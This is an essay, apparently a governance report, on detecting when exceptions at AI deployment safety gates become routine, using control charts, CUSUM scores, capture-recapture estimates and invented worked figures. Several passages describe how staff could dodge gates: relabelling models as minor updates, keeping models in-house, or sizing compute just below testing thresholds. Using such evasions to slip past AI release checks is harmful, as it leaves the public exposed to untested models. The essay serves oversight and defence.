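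Drugs approved before these informal deadlines were associated with significantly more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially those that regulators had rushed most. The researchers attribute this to officials hurrying to finish pending work, although the drugs may also have differed in other ways. These were ordinary approvals, so a gatekeeper should check whether passes, as well as exceptions, cluster before launches.

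Bunching can also be innocent, because staff often repair a model until it meets the limit and then stop. Suppose the limit on some failure rate is 2%, and over two years 14 results fall just below it and three just above. If results this close to the limit were equally likely to fall on either side, at least 14 of the 17 would pass only about 0.6% of the time, but repairs could produce the same pattern. The reviewer should therefore look at first attempts separately. If those bunch too, someone may have run an unofficial test beforehand or chosen the prompts after seeing some results.

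Harm after release is the measure closest to what a gate is meant to prevent, but it is hard to compare fairly between exceptions and ordinary releases. A release to forty laboratories will probably cause fewer incidents than a public launch because fewer people use the model, so the reviewer has to divide the number of incidents by the amount of use. Staff may also watch releases made under an exception more closely, which would make exceptions look more harmful than they are.

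### A worked example with 40 checks a quarter

The figures in this example are invented. A company makes 40 gate checks a quarter, and over the past two years it passed 5% of them by exception, an average of two a quarter. Some quarters will have more by chance. Factories and hospitals deal with this kind of variation by plotting each period's rate on a control chart, with limits that should contain nearly all the points if nothing has changed. The usual upper limit for a proportion, given in University of Minnesota Morris' *P Chart*, is

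$$p + 3\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = 0.05 + 3\sqrt{\frac{0.05 \times 0.95}{40}} \approx 0.153$$

where $p$ is the past rate and $n$ is the number of checks. The square root is the standard deviation of the quarterly rate, which statisticians write as sigma, so this is a three-sigma limit. Six exceptions in a quarter are 15%, just within the limit. Seven are 17.5% and call for a review.

If the true rate were still 5%, the company would have seven or more exceptions in about one quarter out of 295, or once every 74 years. This is close to the textbook rate of one false alarm in about 370 points for normally distributed data, which Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen (2018) cite in *Sense and sensibility*. An alarm may still have a good explanation, such as a new requirement that many models did not yet meet.

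The same limit can miss a slow rise. Suppose the next two years go as follows.

| Quarter | Exceptions in 40 checks | Rate | Exceptions in the last four quarters | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 5% | — | 0 |
| 2 | 3 | 7.5% | — | 0.08 |
| 3 | 3 | 7.5% | — | 0.16 |
| 4 | 4 | 10% | 12 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 4 | 10% | 14 | 1.81 |
| 6 | 5 | 12.5% | 16 | 3.38 |
| 7 | 5 | 12.5% | 18 | 4.96 |
| 8 | 6 | 15% | 20 | 7.28 |

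The exception rate has tripled, but no quarter has crossed the limit.

One solution is to pool several quarters. *The Aggregate Point Rule for Identifying Shifts on P Charts* (Wheeler, Davis and Brilli, 2018) combines several periods into a single point and calculates its limit from the larger number of checks. Pooling four quarters gives 160 checks and lowers the limit to about 10.2%, so 17 exceptions are enough to require a review. The company has 18 by the seventh quarter. Hospitals often wait instead for eight successive points on the same side of the average, which takes at least two years with quarterly data. Here, that rule could not raise an alarm before the ninth quarter, because the first quarter is exactly on the average.

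Wheeler and colleagues let users choose which points to pool after looking at the chart. This makes false alarms more likely, because people tend to pick the worst stretch. A company can reduce the problem by always pooling the latest four quarters.

The last column of the table shows another solution, a cumulative sum or CUSUM, which adds up small excesses over time. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*, an article on monitoring surgeons, gives the formula for yes-or-no outcomes. To look for a doubling from 5% to 10%, the company updates its score, $S$, after each quarter, $t$, with $k$ exceptions:

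$$S_t = \max\left(0,\; S_{t-1} + k\ln\frac{0.10}{0.05} + (40-k)\ln\frac{0.90}{0.95}\right)$$

Each exception adds about 0.69 to the score, and each ordinary pass subtracts about 0.05. The score can't fall below zero, so a year with few exceptions can't offset a later year with many. If a score of 4 triggers a review, this method also detects the rise in the seventh quarter. A company whose true exception rate stayed at 5% would go at least 13 years, on average, before a false alarm. With a trigger of 3, the review would come one quarter earlier, but false alarms would be more frequent.

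Waiting for an unbroken series of increases is a poor way to detect an upward drift. In *Run Charts Revisited*, Anhøj and Olesen (2014) simulated a steady rise of 0.3 standard deviations per point. A rule based on a long series of increases detected the drift in only about 20% of charts with 100 points. Two other rules, one based on long runs on the same side of the median and the other on unusually few crossings of the median, detected it almost every time with 20 points.

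The company also has to keep its baseline fixed. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* (Sibanda and Sibanda, 2007) used data from 2001 to 2004 as the baseline for monitoring births in 2005. If the company recalculated its baseline from the eight quarters in the table, the past rate would become 10% and the limit for one quarter about 24%, so it would take ten exceptions in one quarter to trigger a review. The company would be treating its past exceptions as normal, as NASA's engineers did with O-ring damage.

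Statistical alarms can lead to useful investigations. Since 2007, an Imperial College system has used CUSUM charts to look for high death rates across 122 diagnoses and procedures at English hospitals. Each alert is assessed individually before it goes to the hospital. According to *Investigating the association of alerts from a national mortality surveillance system*, written by the group behind the system, the alerts were critical in triggering the first investigation into Stafford Hospital, which exposed severe failings in emergency care.

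### When there are too few releases for statistics

A frontier developer may make only 12 major release decisions a year. If its past exception rate is 5%, three exceptions in a year would exceed the three-sigma limit. But if the true rate tripled to 15%, the developer would have only a 26% chance of reaching three exceptions that year. Pooling three years of decisions would raise the chance of detecting the increase to about 46%, but by then the models and probably the rules would have changed. The company with 160 checks a year would have roughly a 95% chance of detecting the same increase within one year.

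Short records are a problem even for companies with more checks. Anhøj and Wentzel-Larsen cite a general recommendation of 20 to 30 data points for a common set of control chart rules, or at least five years of quarterly data. Wheeler and colleagues explain that rules that count points above or below the average also become unreliable when the rate is close to zero. A developer with few releases will have many quarters without an exception.

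Counting each requirement as a separate check gives larger numbers, but they can mislead. The control limit assumes that exceptions are independent, but one rushed launch might miss five requirements for the same reason. Those five exceptions would provide little more information about the company's habits than one.

A developer with few releases therefore has to read every case closely. The reviewer can list all the exceptions to one requirement in date order, with the original limit at the top. Suppose the limit on successful attacks is 2%, and the company has granted exceptions for rates of 2.4%, 2.9% and 3.5%. The second and third rates are each about 20% higher than the one before, but the third is 75% above the limit. Three cases are too few to establish a statistical trend. But if the third request relies mainly on the second exception for its justification, the reviewer already has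 a good reason to object.

Knowing how an exception turned out can bias a close reading of the decision to grant it. To reduce this bias, the company can give someone uninvolved only the evidence available at the time and ask whether they would have approved the exception. The review should also cover models the company released under an override or a newly loosened rule, since these may show drift that the exceptions do not.

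### Remedies against routine exceptions

No frontier developer has published a register long enough to test these remedies. The arguments for them rest mostly on reasoning about how they would work, with some evidence and advice from other fields.

Automatic expiry ends exceptions that everyone has forgotten, but it doesn't stop a company from renewing them every month. The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on their procedures, recommends in *Regulatory Waivers and Exemptions* (2017) that agencies announce how long a waiver lasts, "even if indefinite". Deployment gates should be stricter and require an end date for every exception.

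A cap on exceptions is simple to enforce but doesn't distinguish justified exceptions from unjustified ones. In the worked example, a cap of three a quarter would be too low in about 14% of quarters even if the underlying rate stayed at 5%. The company would then have to refuse a justified request or find a way around the cap. Staff may also treat the cap as an allowance of three exceptions every quarter. A better rule would let the company exceed the cap with the board's approval.

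Requiring approval from a higher level at each renewal makes it harder for one manager to keep extending the same exception. The head of safety might approve the first request, an executive outside the product division the second, and the board's safety committee the third. Under this rule, NASA's booster manager could not have waived the launch constraint six times on his own authority. Each approver needs the full original file, not a summary. The company should also count all renewals of an exception to the same requirement together, even across models, so that staff can't return to the lowest level by filing a new request for the next model.

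An approver from outside the launch team has less reason to protect the launch date. Stelling and colleagues argue that independent oversight in other high-risk industries helps stop commercial pressure from overriding safety. But seven of the twelve AI companies they assessed scored 0% for internal audit, and none had a central function to coordinate all its risk management. Many companies would therefore have to create or strengthen an independent role before they could use outside approvers properly.

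Reviews after release are most useful when the company approved an exception in a hurry and can still withdraw the model. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, as summarized by the Cato Institute, proposes a "holding tank" in which some drugs approved during busy periods would need a second review before final clearance. It also suggests spreading approvals more evenly over time. The paper's findings on adverse effects support both ideas but do not show that either would work. An AI developer could adapt the holding tank by limiting access to a model until a second group has reviewed the exception.

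The last remedy is to require a decision after repeated exceptions. After the third exception to one requirement in a year, for example, the developer would have to fix the cause by a set date or openly change the requirement. ACUS similarly recommends that agencies consider revising a regulation after granting many similar waivers. Requiring a decision is probably the best remedy for a badly written rule, but it could also make a gradual loosening of standards official. To guard against this, a developer that relaxes a requirement can keep testing releases against the old one for a year and report how many would have failed.

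### What a low exception rate can hide

A company can have few exceptions because its thresholds are lax. All twelve companies in Stelling and colleagues' assessment scored below 25% for defining how much risk they would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving measurable conditions for them. Ziosi and colleagues add that developers apply thresholds inconsistently and often leave out safety margins.

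The reviewer should check what share of models fail on the first attempt. Suppose two companies each make 200 checks and grant two exceptions. At the first, 40 models failed initially and staff repaired 38 of them. At the second, only the two models with exceptions failed. The second company may have excellent models, but its tests may also be too easy. It could find out by putting a deliberately weakened model through the gate without telling the testers.

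Unrecorded overrides are harder to find. Brundage and colleagues warn that public information rarely shows whether a company softened or withheld negative findings. A reviewer with inside access can compare the register with a second source, such as deployment logs and staff interviews. Suppose the register contains 12 overrides and the second source reveals 10, six of which are also in the register. If the two sources are independent, the estimated total is $12 \times 10 / 6 = 20$. The reviewer has found 16, so about four are still missing. The real number is probably higher, because someone who hides an override from the register is likely to hide it from interviewers too.

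A low rate of exceptions is more reassuring when models sometimes fail the tests, the rules have not become looser, and an independent search finds no unrecorded exceptions. Without this information, readers can't rule out that a company with a rate of 1% has a weaker gate than one with a rate of 8%.

### When people can't get an exception

ACUS points out that general rules sometimes fit a particular situation badly, and that emergencies can make compliance impossible. If a company bans all exceptions to keep them from becoming routine, staff in these situations have no lawful way to proceed. They may delay a test until after the launch, describe a new model as a minor update, or call a public release a pilot. The register would then be empty because staff were avoiding the gate.

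Before the Columbia accident, NASA's managers avoided a waiver by classifying a large foam loss as an "action". An AI developer could do something similar by keeping a model in-house. Ziosi and colleagues note that outsiders know far less about internal deployment decisions than about public releases, so they would struggle to notice this.

This is a good argument for allowing exceptions, but not for making them easy to get. The developer has to make avoiding the gate at least as difficult as openly requesting an exception. Classifying a model as a minor update, moving it to a less strict category or postponing a required test should need the same approver as an exception, and the decision should go in the same register.

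The reviewer can also look for models that fall just below the threshold for mandatory testing. If a company requires full tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute, a series of models using 3.8 or 3.9 times as much as the last tested version would deserve a closer look. The developer may have chosen those sizes because of cost, but its planning documents should show whether staff chose them before anyone discussed the tests.
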